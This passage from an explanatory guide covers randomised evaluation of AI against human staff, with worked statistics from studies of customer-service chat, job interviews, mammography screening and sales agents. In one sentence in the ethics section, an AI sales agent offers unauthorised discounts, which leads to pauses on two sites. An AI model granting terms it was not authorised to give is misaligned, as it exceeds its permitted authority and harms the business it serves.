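| 1% | 1,500 | 148,000 | 149,500 |

Holding back a small share of cases for humans reduces their work but lengthens the study. The study needs at least about 1,480 held-back cases, however many the AI handles, because more AI cases don't reduce the uncertainty about the human baseline. A shop with 14,000 AI-eligible chats a month that holds back 10% would finish in about five weeks. A shop with 700 would need almost two years, so it should split its chats evenly between AI and humans, which would take under nine months.

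The held-back chats should join the ordinary queue without a label, since staff who know they are being measured may try harder than usual. The company also needs enough staff to handle these chats. In the larger shop, which receives 20,000 chats a month and already sends 6,000 to its staff, the holdout adds 1,400 to the staff's load, an increase of 23%. Without extra staff hours, the test would compare the AI with overworked staff. After the test, the company can keep a smaller permanent holdout to check whether the AI or the staff have changed.

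Some companies will want different shares for different kinds of case. Hard chats are scarce, so the larger shop might hold back 50% of them and only 5% of the simple ones. The analyst then has to undo the difference by weighting each case by one over its chance of landing where it did. Write e(x) for the chance that a case of type x goes to a human, H for an indicator that equals 1 if it did and 0 if the AI took it, Y for the result and N for the number of eligible cases:

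Human baseline = (1/N) × Σ H × Y / e(x)
AI result = (1/N) × Σ (1 − H) × Y / (1 − e(x))

The shop has 14,000 eligible chats, of which 13,000 are simple and 1,000 are hard. Staff receive 650 simple chats and resolve 624, and receive 500 hard ones and resolve 350. Their unweighted rate is 84.7%. Weighting counts each of their simple chats 20 times and each hard one twice, so the human baseline is (624 × 20 + 350 × 2) / 14,000 = 94.1%. The AI's unweighted rate is 90.4% and its weighted rate is 89.0%. Even in a properly randomised study, the AI would appear to lead by 5.7 points without the weights, when it actually trails by 5.1.

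The company set the values of e(x), so it knows them exactly. But the human baseline is still unreliable when the share of chats held back for humans is very small. At a 1% holdout, each held-back chat stands for 100, so a few unlucky results can shift the whole baseline. If the share for some type of case is zero, overlap fails and the study has no human results for that type.

### Job interviews: a random choice of interviewer

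Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, used random assignment on 70,000 applicants for real entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions assigned some applicants to a human recruiter and some to an AI voice agent that followed the same interview guide, and let a third group choose between the two. After the interview, applicants took a standardised test. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and test scores and made the hiring decision.

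The firm received 70,884 applications and randomised the 67,056 that were eligible. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications in the direct AI and human arms. An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives the results for each arm.

| Share of all assigned applications | AI interviewer (40,103) | Human interviewer (13,557) | Difference | Relative increase |
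|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +1.03 points | 12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +0.99 points | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% | +0.80 points | 17% |

The 95% interval for the last difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points. Jabarian and Henkel set no non-inferiority margin, but an interval entirely above zero would satisfy any margin. The 2026 version also reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

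The percentages look low because they are shares of everyone in each arm, including people who never completed an interview. In 5% of the AI interviews with a transcript, the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI, and in 7% the system failed. Comparing only completed interviews would have left these interviews out.

Recruiters knew whether the AI or a human had conducted each interview, and in the human arm they judged interviews they had held themselves. They may have been more lenient towards the AI's applicants, which would raise offers and, through them, job starts. If leniency alone explained the extra recruits, they would probably leave sooner. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% from the AI arm were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% from the human arm. That is reassuring, though random assignment doesn't protect this comparison from bias, because the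 interviewer influenced who received an offer.

The experiment therefore supports a claim about interviewing when people still decide whom to hire. Part of the benefit may also come from speed, since the AI could interview applicants as soon as they were invited. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. He accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. Results also differ between tasks. The 2025 version cites a study of debt-collection calls in which AI callers did worse than people.

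#### What happened when applicants chose

The third arm contained 13,396 applications, and 78% of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI. Those who picked the AI scored an average of 3.14 out of 6 on the language test and 47.5 out of 100 on the analytical test, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who picked a human. If the firm had let every applicant choose, the AI would have interviewed weaker applicants on average, and a comparison of hiring rates would have been biased against it.

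Some of the difference in scores may have arisen after people chose an interviewer, because the interview could affect who went on to take the test. Jabarian and Henkel therefore also compared people who chose an interviewer with people who were assigned the same kind. They had preregistered this comparison in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025). The pattern was the same but weaker, and three of the four differences were no longer significant once they added controls.

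The place of the interview created a larger imbalance. Applicants who walked into a recruitment centre chose the AI less often (69%) than those who applied remotely (82%), so walk-ins made up 37% of the people who chose a human but only 23% of those who chose the AI. Recruiters made offers to a far larger share of walk-ins than of remote applicants. If, for illustration, 25% of walk-ins and 3% of remote applicants received offers whoever interviewed them, the offer rate would be 11.2% among people who chose a human and 8.1% among those who chose the AI. This would be a gap of 3 points in favour of human interviewers, even though the choice of interviewer had no effect on offers. The randomised arms show a gap of 1 point in favour of the AI.

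A firm could correct for the walk-ins because it records them, but applicants' expectations are harder to observe. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up analysis by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, which models applicants as choosing the interviewer with whom they expect to appear stronger. Such a choice depends directly on the potential outcomes, which makes it about the worst routing rule for a fair comparison. Comparing everyone in the choice arm with everyone in the human arm still measures the effect of offering a choice.

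### Mammography: a trial of the whole service

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening either with AI support or by the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI-supported procedure. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or more. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

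The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. To meet the margin, the rate with AI support could be at most 20% higher, in relative terms, than with standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final publication, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met the 20% margin.

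The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. The interval is wide, even with more than 50,000 women in each group, because the outcome is so rare.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
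|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (76 more) and did 44% fewer readings. Recalls were 8% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers found may have been tumours that would have surfaced only after two years, or never. Interval cancers are the better test of whether screening misses dangerous disease, and on that outcome the trial showed non-inferiority but not superiority.

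At least one radiologist, who could see the AI's score, read each mammogram in the AI group. The AI completed no cases alone, so the trial can't provide an estimate of the effect on AI-kept cases. It measured the whole-service effect of having software sort the scans and mark suspicious areas while radiologists make the decisions. It can't separate the value of the sorting from that of the marking, and it gives no direct evidence on letting the software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them.

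Hernström and colleagues analysed women in the groups they were first assigned to. The AI group therefore included 342 women who received standard reading because the software failed. They made up 0.6% of the group, too few to dilute the result noticeably. When women had to return because of poor images, the computer system automatically randomised them again, which moved 56 of them to the other procedure. The analysis kept these 56 in their first group too. Radiologists necessarily knew which procedure they were using, so before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. This kept the keener readers from concentrating in one group. The results come from four sites in one region, with one make of scanner and one version of the software.

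### Sales chat: selection after a random draw

A randomised study can lose its protection against selection bias if it measures success only among people who took part. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) evaluates Javo, a sales agent that advises visitors to shopping and travel sites. The company that operates Javo ran the study itself. Tannenbaum is its founder and chief executive, and he reports no independent statistical review, study registration or external ethics approval.

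One part of the study compares Javo, an AI agent, with human sales staff on 20 sites that already had live chat and 59 people to staff it. The sites randomly assigned visitors to see Javo, the human chat, another AI agent or no agent. The comparison with humans includes only visitors who first arrived during staffed hours. This restriction doesn't bias the comparison, because the assignment can't affect when someone first arrives. The main outcome is "engaged conversion", the share of visitors who sent at least one message and then bought, booked or became a sales lead. It was 11.26% for Javo and 11.20% for the human staff, a relative difference of +0.5% with a 95% interval from −5.0% to +6.0%.

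The study's abstract, results and conclusion give a margin of 7%, but its sections on design, hypotheses and statistical power give 10%. In absolute terms, these are shortfalls of about 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points. The lower end of the interval, −5.0%, is within both margins, so the conclusion is the same with either. The published p-value of 0.004 matches the 7% margin; a 10% margin would give about 0.0001. The study has no registered plan, so readers can't check which margin came first.

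The choice of outcome matters more. Javo's chat window was labeled as AI, while the human chat window showed an employee's first name, so the two may have attracted messages from different kinds of visitors. Across the whole study, 8.07% of visitors offered Javo sent a message, compared with 5.80% of those offered human chat, although the Javo figure covers 100 sites and the human figure covers 20.

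Suppose these rates applied to two groups of 10,000 visitors each. Javo would have 807 conversations and about 91 buyers, and the human staff would have 580 conversations and 65 buyers. Suppose also that everyone who would write to a person would also write to an AI. Then 580 of Javo's 807 visitors would have written to either, and the other 227 only to an AI. If those 227 are regular customers of whom 20% buy anyway, Javo converts 7.8% of the other 580, far below the staff's 11.2%. If they are casual browsers of whom 2% buy, Javo converts 14.9% of the 580. Javo's "engaged conversion" is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether Javo is much worse or much better than the staff at selling to the same visitors.

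Tannenbaum recognises that the two groups of engaged visitors may differ. In his plan, he promises to bound the resulting bias and to compare all assigned visitors, whether or not they wrote. He reports neither in the results for the human comparison. Comparing all assigned visitors would have solved the problem, but the estimate would have been less precise, because more than nine in ten visitors never write and their purchases add noise. If 2.2% of all visitors buy, as Tannenbaum assumed when planning the study, ruling out a 10% shortfall among the 5.8% who write would take about 1.1 million visitors in each arm. The human arm had 0.9 million, and he expected only half of them to arrive in staffed hours.

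Counting only engaged visitors is valid when the two options are identical up to the point of engagement. In another part of the study, Javo and a general-purpose AI model used the same chat window and greeting, and visitors wrote their first message before either model replied. Engagement rates were 8.07% and 8.06%, respectively. The study could have brought the human comparison closer to this by showing all visitors the same neutral chat button and assigning them at random after their first message.

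Satisfaction scores introduce further selection because only some visitors answer the survey. Javo scored 4.42 out of 5 and the human staff 4.43, but these averages come from about 9,600 survey responses, while the human comparison had 93,000 engaged visitors.

### The ethics of withholding either option

Random assignment denies some people an option that might have served them better. The usual justification is that nobody yet knows which option is better for the cases being randomly assigned. In a human holdout, the held-back customers get the service everyone had before the AI was introduced, perhaps with a longer wait. The treatment of the other 90% needs more justification. They get the newer service whether or not the company measures it.

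In some cases there is no real uncertainty about whether AI or a human would do better. A customer who reports that a thief is emptying her account, for example, needs whichever option is known to be quicker and safer. The shop should remove such chats before the draw, because removing them afterwards would bring selection back. It should also state that its result doesn't cover them.

Letting people opt out before random assignment can also narrow the population without biasing the comparison. Screening invitations for the MASAI trial described the study, and women could opt out at their visit. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined, all before random assignment, so the population narrowed only slightly.

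A job applicant has more to lose from an unwanted assignment, since refusing to talk to an AI may mean losing the chance of a job. In the interview experiment, the voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision, and a University of Chicago ethics committee approved the study. A firm could also offer a human interviewer to anyone who objects. It can still compare the groups as originally assigned, as long as it counts applicants who switch in the AI arm.

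Researchers also need a rule for stopping early if one option proves harmful. The MASAI researchers examined safety after the first 80,000 women. In the Javo study, weekly checks led to pauses on two sites after an agent had offered unauthorised discounts. The plan kept visitors to those sites in their assigned groups.

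## Cases the AI hands over, and what they do to the human queue

A shop that sorts its chats before anyone replies can randomly assign the ones marked for the AI to either the AI or a person, and get a fair comparison. Many services don't sort in advance, or sort only roughly. The AI starts on a chat, and a monitoring program, the customer or a member of staff may later move it to a person. The handover depends on how the chat has gone, so it is a result of using the AI, just as a bad rating is. Handovers also change the work of the people who receive them, which changes the human baseline.

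### Chats the AI would keep and chats it would hand over

Suppose a customer writes about a missing refund. The assistant asks twice for the order number, the customer gets annoyed, and the monitor passes the chat to a clerk. If a clerk had answered from the start, there would have been no handover, and the shop would not have known that the assistant would fail on this chat.

Every chat still belongs to one of two groups, those the AI would keep if it started them and those it would hand over. Statisticians call such groups principal strata. *Bounding, an accessible method for estimating principal causal effects, examined and explained* (2017) explains that a case's group can be treated as fixed before random assignment, even if nobody can observe it, because it depends only on what would happen under each option. The shop can observe a chat's group only if it assigns the chat to the AI.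 Comparing the AI's kept chats with all of the staff's chats doesn't solve this problem, because the staff's chats include both groups. *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables* (2020) traces warnings against that kind of comparison back to 1957.

Random assignment does reveal how large the groups are. If the AI keeps 70% of the chats assigned to it, then about 70% of the staff's chats are also ones it would have kept. The staff's overall result is therefore a mixture with known weights:

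E[Y(H)] = 0.7 × E[Y(H) | would be kept] + 0.3 × E[Y(H) | would be handed over]

In the invented shop, staff resolve 88.2% of all chats. The AI resolves 89.0% of the chats it keeps, and staff resolve 74.3% of the chats it hands over. The equation has two unknowns, so many pairs of values satisfy it.

| Humans on chats the AI would keep | Humans on chats it would hand over | AI's effect on kept chats | Effect of starting with the AI on handed-over chats |
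|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.7% | −11.0 points | +13.7 points |
| 94.1% | 74.3% | −5.1 points | 0 |
| 88.2% | 88.2% | +0.8 points | −13.9 points |
| 83.1% | 100% | +5.9 points | −25.7 points |

All four rows fit the same data and give the same overall effect of −3.6 points. The experiment determines that overall effect but not how it divides between the two groups. In the third row, the AI matches staff on the chats it keeps, and the whole loss comes from customers who reach a clerk late and irritated.

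The shop needs a further assumption to choose between the rows. If it assumes that a failed attempt by the AI does no harm, it gets the second row. It could also assume that recorded features of the chats, such as topic or length of the first message, capture every relevant difference between the groups. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) develops this approach, in which the analyst uses those features to estimate the probability that a case belongs to each group. No test can fully confirm this assumption, because nobody sees both how a customer reacts to the AI and how they would have reacted to a clerk.

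Drug trials face the same difficulty when patients on a new drug need a rescue medicine. ICH, the international body that harmonises technical rules for medicines, classes the use of a rescue medicine as an intercurrent event, which is an event after treatment starts that affects how to interpret the outcome. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* applies the idea to online therapy and warns that assigning people to such hidden groups requires untestable assumptions.

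The split between cases the AI keeps and cases it hands over also changes with each version of the AI. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a randomised test of a redesigned assistant. Responses that sent the user to a human after a request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of all turns, and responses that offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the rate at which users reached a human barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. A company could say the redesign almost halved escalation or left it almost unchanged, depending on which event it counts. A score for kept cases can therefore also change because the company has changed its definition of a handover.

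### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using a label that existed before the AI started answering chats. It studies the supervised assistant at Taobao. Alibaba used employee IDs to randomise 647 customer service workers, 302 to the AI and 345 to a control group. From 1 to 14 August 2024, humans handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, the AI answered eligible chats for the first group, who supervised it and handled their other chats. The control workers still handled all of their chats. The data cover 680,676 chats.

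The platform classified incoming chats as AI-eligible if they raised a standard issue that the AI might resolve alone. It did this in both arms, including for control workers, who had no AI. Because the platform assigned the label before the AI replied, the AI's performance on a chat couldn't affect it, so the control workers' eligible chats show how humans handle the same kind of work. Handed-over chats would have had no such comparison group, because control workers had no AI to hand chats to them.

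Wang and colleagues averaged the results for each worker on each day, and estimated the effect as a difference between two changes:

effect = (AI group after − AI group before) − (control group after − control group before)

Random assignment alone would justify comparing the two groups after 15 August. Subtracting the earlier results makes the estimate more precise by removing lasting differences between workers. The table's 95% intervals for ratings and repeat contacts are calculated from the published standard errors. A repeat contact is one where the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

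| Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible (5.8% of chats) | −15% | +2.3 points (−0.6 to +5.2) | −0.412 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
| AI-ineligible (94.2%) | −2% | +0.2 points (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.091 (+0.03 to +0.16) |
| All | −3% | +0.3 points (−0.5 to +1.1) | +0.055 (−0.01 to +0.12) |

Customers with eligible chats got faster service but rated it 0.412 lower, a large drop relative to an average rating of 3.57. This drop is the effect of giving a chat to the AI with human backup, and humans eventually took over about 65% of those chats. It therefore corresponds to the −3.6 points in the invented shop, where every chat starts with the AI, and not to the effect on the cases the AI kept.

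Wang and colleagues conclude from repeat contacts that the AI "does not materially affect" whether customers get their issue resolved, but they set no non-inferiority margin. For eligible chats, the interval reaches 5.2 extra repeat contacts per 100 chats, so the AI would fail a non-inferiority test even with a 5-point margin. When they averaged by worker and hour instead of by worker and day, the estimate was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The worker-day estimate was nearly the same, but its wider interval included zero.

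The interval for all chats lies within a 2-point margin, but so few chats were eligible that even a 5.2-point rise among them would add only 0.3 points to the total.

Only 17% of chats received a rating. The share was similar in both groups before and after the AI arrived, which is reassuring, but the kinds of customers who rated could still have differed. Frustrated customers seem to rate more often. In a later comparison of chats by type of handover, 23% of chats in the group for frustrated customers had ratings, counting the matched human chats, compared with 16% in the group for chats the AI kept. If the AI made mainly dissatisfied customers more likely to rate, average ratings would fall further than average satisfaction.

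Workers with the AI made up 46.7% of the sample but had 41.9% of the eligible chats in the treatment period. They had worked slightly less before the experiment, with 45.4% of the worker-days, which explains part of the gap. Chance differences in workload may explain the rest. But if the AI affected which chats received the label or reached these workers, the two sets of eligible chats would be less alike than the design implies. Wang and colleagues report that the routing algorithm did not change and that the mix of issues stayed stable.

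#### Better ratings on chats the AI never touched

Ratings also rose on the ineligible chats, which humans handled from start to finish in both groups. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent 6 fewer seconds per chat on other things, compared with an average of 213 seconds across all chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI freed some of the workers' attention. The change in time is small, so this may not fully explain the higher ratings.

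Pay may have contributed. Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus for ineligible chats, but they describe pay for eligible chats as based on volume, regardless of who did the work. If the bonus did not apply to eligible chats, workers had a reason to concentrate on the ineligible ones.

Whatever the cause, the effect on the whole service did not equal the share of cases given to the AI times the effect on those cases. That calculation gives a change in the average rating of 0.058 × −0.412, or −0.02. The estimate for all chats was +0.055, because a small gain on 94% of chats outweighed a large loss on 6%. Detecting both the gain and the loss requires separate estimates for the eligible chats and the rest.

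### Results by type of handover

Wang and colleagues also examined whether humans could rescue a chat after the AI had failed. They divided the AI group's eligible chats into four types. In technical handovers, an algorithm detected that the request had moved beyond the AI's abilities. In emotional handovers, an algorithm detected frustration or doubt. In worker-initiated handovers, the supervisor stepped in before any algorithm flagged the chat. The AI finished the remaining chats alone.

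They then tried to match each of these chats to an eligible chat from the control group, using 12 features that included the issue category, the worker's earlier record, and the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message. A language model scored the sentiment and urgency. They found matches for 11,069 of the 11,507 chats in the AI group.

| Type | Matched AI chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
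|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the AI | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.858 |
| Technical handover | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Emotional handover | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker-initiated handover | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.524 |

The lengths here differ from the published percentages because Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of chat length and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is approximately correct only for small changes. They report a 64.6% reduction for chats the AI kept, but a coefficient of −0.646 means a 48% reduction.

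This evidence suggests that customers forgive the AI for passing on a request it can't handle, but not for annoying them before doing so. The chats the AI finished alone account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, even though those customers came back no more often than the matched customers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's style of communication.

These results are weaker evidence than the randomised ones, because the type of handover depends on what happens during the chat, while the matching uses only features of the customer, the worker and the opening message. Suppose one customer in twelve has a claim that the rules don't allow and gives a rating of 2.6 whoever answers, while everyone else gives 3.5. If those customers make up all the emotional handovers and their first messages look ordinary, the chats they are matched with will average about 3.4. The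 comparison would then show a fall of about 0.8 points even if neither the AI nor the handover had any effect.

For chats the AI kept, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. No one got visibly angry in these chats and no request changed partway through, whereas some of the matched human chats must have been harder than they looked at the start. Humans might therefore have earned higher ratings on the kept chats than they did on the matched ones, which would make the true effect worse than −0.858. Worker-initiated handovers are more difficult to judge, because supervisors may have picked chats that looked unusually hard or chats they knew how to fix.

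The randomised result is a partial check on the four rating effects. Their average, weighted by the number of chats, is −0.45, close to the −0.412 from the randomised comparison. But as in the invented shop, different sets of effects can give the same average. If the matched comparison makes emotional handovers look worse than they were, it could also make another type look better, and the two errors could cancel out.

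Wang and colleagues also found that workers put less effort into chats they received after an emotional handover. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 9.9 after other handovers, and took less initiative. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that workers make less effort because they know how hard it is to win such a customer over. But emotional handovers also came later in the chat, so workers may have sent fewer messages partly because there was less left to do. Wang and colleagues conclude that humans should intervene earlier. Alibaba could test whether this helps by randomly varying how sensitive the monitor is, so that similar chats reach a human at different times. All these effects were measured on a 2024 system, and their sizes could change with a newer AI, which would keep, fail and annoy different customers.

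### How deployment changes human performance

At Taobao, ratings of human workers improved on the chats the AI never touched, while customers in the chats the AI handed over were already upset when they reached a worker. The AI handled only a small share of the work. A service that gives most cases to an AI may change its human workers' results much more, and in several ways at once.

#### Harder cases

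An AI can make human workers look slower by leaving them the harder cases. In a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues, reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a company randomly assigned 3,144 potential credit-card customers to 40 sales agents. The agents worked either alone or with a chatbot that made the opening pitch and passed on only the customers who showed interest. The less skilled agents became slower with the chatbot because the customers it passed on were more demanding. In debt collection, too, better AI callers left the harder debts to humans.

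*From Mundane to Creative*, the researchers' own account by Luo, Jia and colleagues, reports that without the chatbot, agents spent most of their time trying to get connected, dealing with people who hung up, and having very short conversations. With the chatbot, nearly every call became a real conversation. Highly skilled agents said they felt elated and less skilled ones said they felt nervous and rejected, but sales performance rose in both groups. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), a summary from Temple University's Translational Research Center, reports that agents with the chatbot nearly doubled credit-card sales and successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions outside the chatbot's training.

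The fair measure here is sales per customer originally assigned, because sales per conversation, time per call and the share of difficult questions answered all depend on which customers the chatbot passed on. After deployment, the weaker agents no longer got the short calls, so a manager who compared agents' speed before and after might wrongly conclude that the weaker ones had lost ability.

#### A different rate of problems

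People may also judge the same case differently when routing concentrates serious cases in the human queue. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 mammograms from routine screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Half came from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Three radiologists reread the images without knowing the share, and their joint decisions could be compared with the original ones.

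| Reading | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally became quicker to recall women. Finding 75 more cancers with 118 more false alarms might be a good exchange on this list, but it would be disastrous in ordinary screening. Among 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer, the same rates would find about 12 more cancers and cause around 3,100 more false alarms.

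The study can't isolate the effect of prevalence. The original readers were different people who had access to biopsy history and reported symptoms. The study readers lacked that information and earlier images, and their decisions had no consequences for patients. A 50% cancer rate is also far higher than routing would produce. If software cleared the lower-risk half of all scans and missed no cancers, the rate in the remaining half would only double, from perhaps 0.6% to 1.2%. In the MASAI trial, which sorted scans by risk, specificity did not fall.

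The Karolinska result shows why human error rates from one queue may not apply to another. A radiologist who recalls many healthy women from a high-risk list might recall far fewer from the low-risk scans the AI keeps. The problem is smaller when researchers compare two ways of working on the same list. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* argues that its comparisons remain valid because every arm had the same high share of cancers. It also argues that its absolute rates shouldn't be applied to a screening programme.

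#### Shorter queues

An AI that takes cases also shortens the line for the rest. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a customer's arrival to the end of the service is one divided by the spare capacity. Suppose staff can complete 100 chats an hour and 95 arrive. The spare capacity is 5 an hour, so the average is one-fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. If an AI takes 20 of those chats, about a fifth of the work, the average falls by four-fifths, to 2.4 minutes. With the shorter wait, customers may well rate the same clerk more highly.

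Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, study this problem in health programmes with limited staff, such as one that supports tuberculosis patients in Kenya. In their model, the measured benefit starts to shrink once enrolment passes a threshold, because patients wait longer for help. Recruiting more patients without adding staff can therefore make a benefit harder to detect, whereas a larger trial usually makes it easier. Boutilier and colleagues recommend reporting service levels alongside trial results. For an AI service, that means publishing how long customers waited for a human during the test and how many staff were on duty.

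#### Loss of practice

People may also lose skills they no longer use. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the software, the doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

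In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% before AI was introduced to 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors' rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that gain disappears in an analysis that adjusts for differences between the doctors. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest initial rates did few procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

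Pedersen and colleagues report no loss of skill, but here too, "no significant change" isn't evidence of equality. For experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, or some 5 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

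Neither study matches a service that routes some cases to an AI, because the doctors still examined every patient. A clerk who no longer sees simple refunds might lose more practice than the doctors did, or might forget little because the task is easy.

Working with AI can also teach people. In a study of customer support agents reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, those who more often followed an AI's suggestions learned faster, even in periods when the tool was unavailable. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment at Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen human agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. Weaker agents got better ratings with it, while the top fifth got worse ratings and more repeat contacts. AI can therefore raise or lower the human baseline, and by different amounts for different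 workers.

### Measuring a baseline that moves

When the AI's share of the work affects human results, each case has more than two potential outcomes. Write Y(H, s) for the result if a human handles a case while the AI takes a share s of all eligible cases, and Y(AI, s) for the result if the AI handles it under the same conditions. Two comparisons then answer different questions:

Effect of moving one case to the AI = E[Y(AI, s) − Y(H, s)]
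Change in human results caused by deployment = E[Y(H, s) − Y(H, 0)]

Randomising single cases within a running service measures how AI compares with humans in that service, but not how introducing AI changes the humans' work, because every human in the study works in a service that already uses AI. The Alibaba experiment measured part of this change by randomising workers. If the company had instead randomised each worker's eligible chats, the same people would have handled the human chats in both groups, and any change in how they worked would have cancelled out.

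#### When to randomise teams or sites

A two-stage design measures both effects. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) describes trials that randomly assign whole clusters of people to a treatment programme, then randomise individuals within each cluster. A company could randomly choose which branches use the AI, then send a random share of eligible chats in those branches to staff. The results might look like this for a company with the same mix of chats as the invented shop, where 70% are eligible.

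| Chats | Branches without AI | Branches with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, handled by the AI | none | 89.0% |
| Eligible, handled by staff | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Ineligible, handled by staff | 74.3% | 76.0% |

In branches that have the AI, its resolution rate on eligible chats is 6.0 points below that of staff, which is the right figure for deciding whether to send it one more chat. The gap is 5.1 points when the AI is compared with staff in branches without it, because lighter workloads have raised the rate for staff in the AI branches by 0.9 points. Those staff also do 1.7 points better on ineligible chats. Leaving out the few held-back chats, branches with the AI resolve 0.7 × 89.0 + 0.3 × 76.0 = 85.1% of all chats, compared with 88.2% in the other branches, so the AI lowers the overall rate by 3.1 points. Without the improvement on ineligible chats, the drop would have been 3.6 points.

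Randomising whole branches requires many more cases, so it is worthwhile only when the effects on other cases are likely to matter, such as when the AI will take a large share of the work, staff are close to full capacity, or the company plans to cut staff after deployment. If it plans cuts, the branches with AI should have the reduced number of staff during the trial. Otherwise the measured benefit would include short queues that disappear after the cuts. If the AI takes few cases and staff have plenty of time, randomising single cases is usually enough. If workers handle separate queues, as at Taobao, randomising workers may be enough. Workers who share a queue should all be in the same arm of the trial, since a shorter queue benefits all of them.

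Randomising branches can create a selection problem. *Estimating Complier Average Causal Effects for Clustered RCTs* (2022) points out that a treatment may change who receives a service, so the people served at treated sites differ from those served elsewhere. If an instant reply encourages customers to ask small questions they would otherwise have dropped, the branches with AI will get easier chats. To avoid this, the company can define the study population before anyone writes in, for example as everyone who placed an order in a given month, and count how many of them were left with an unresolved problem.

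#### Keeping the baseline current

A human baseline measured before deployment reflects different cases, different workloads and people with different recent practice. Even if the baseline was accurate then, the company can't tell whether a later gap between the AI and that baseline comes from the AI or from one of these changes.

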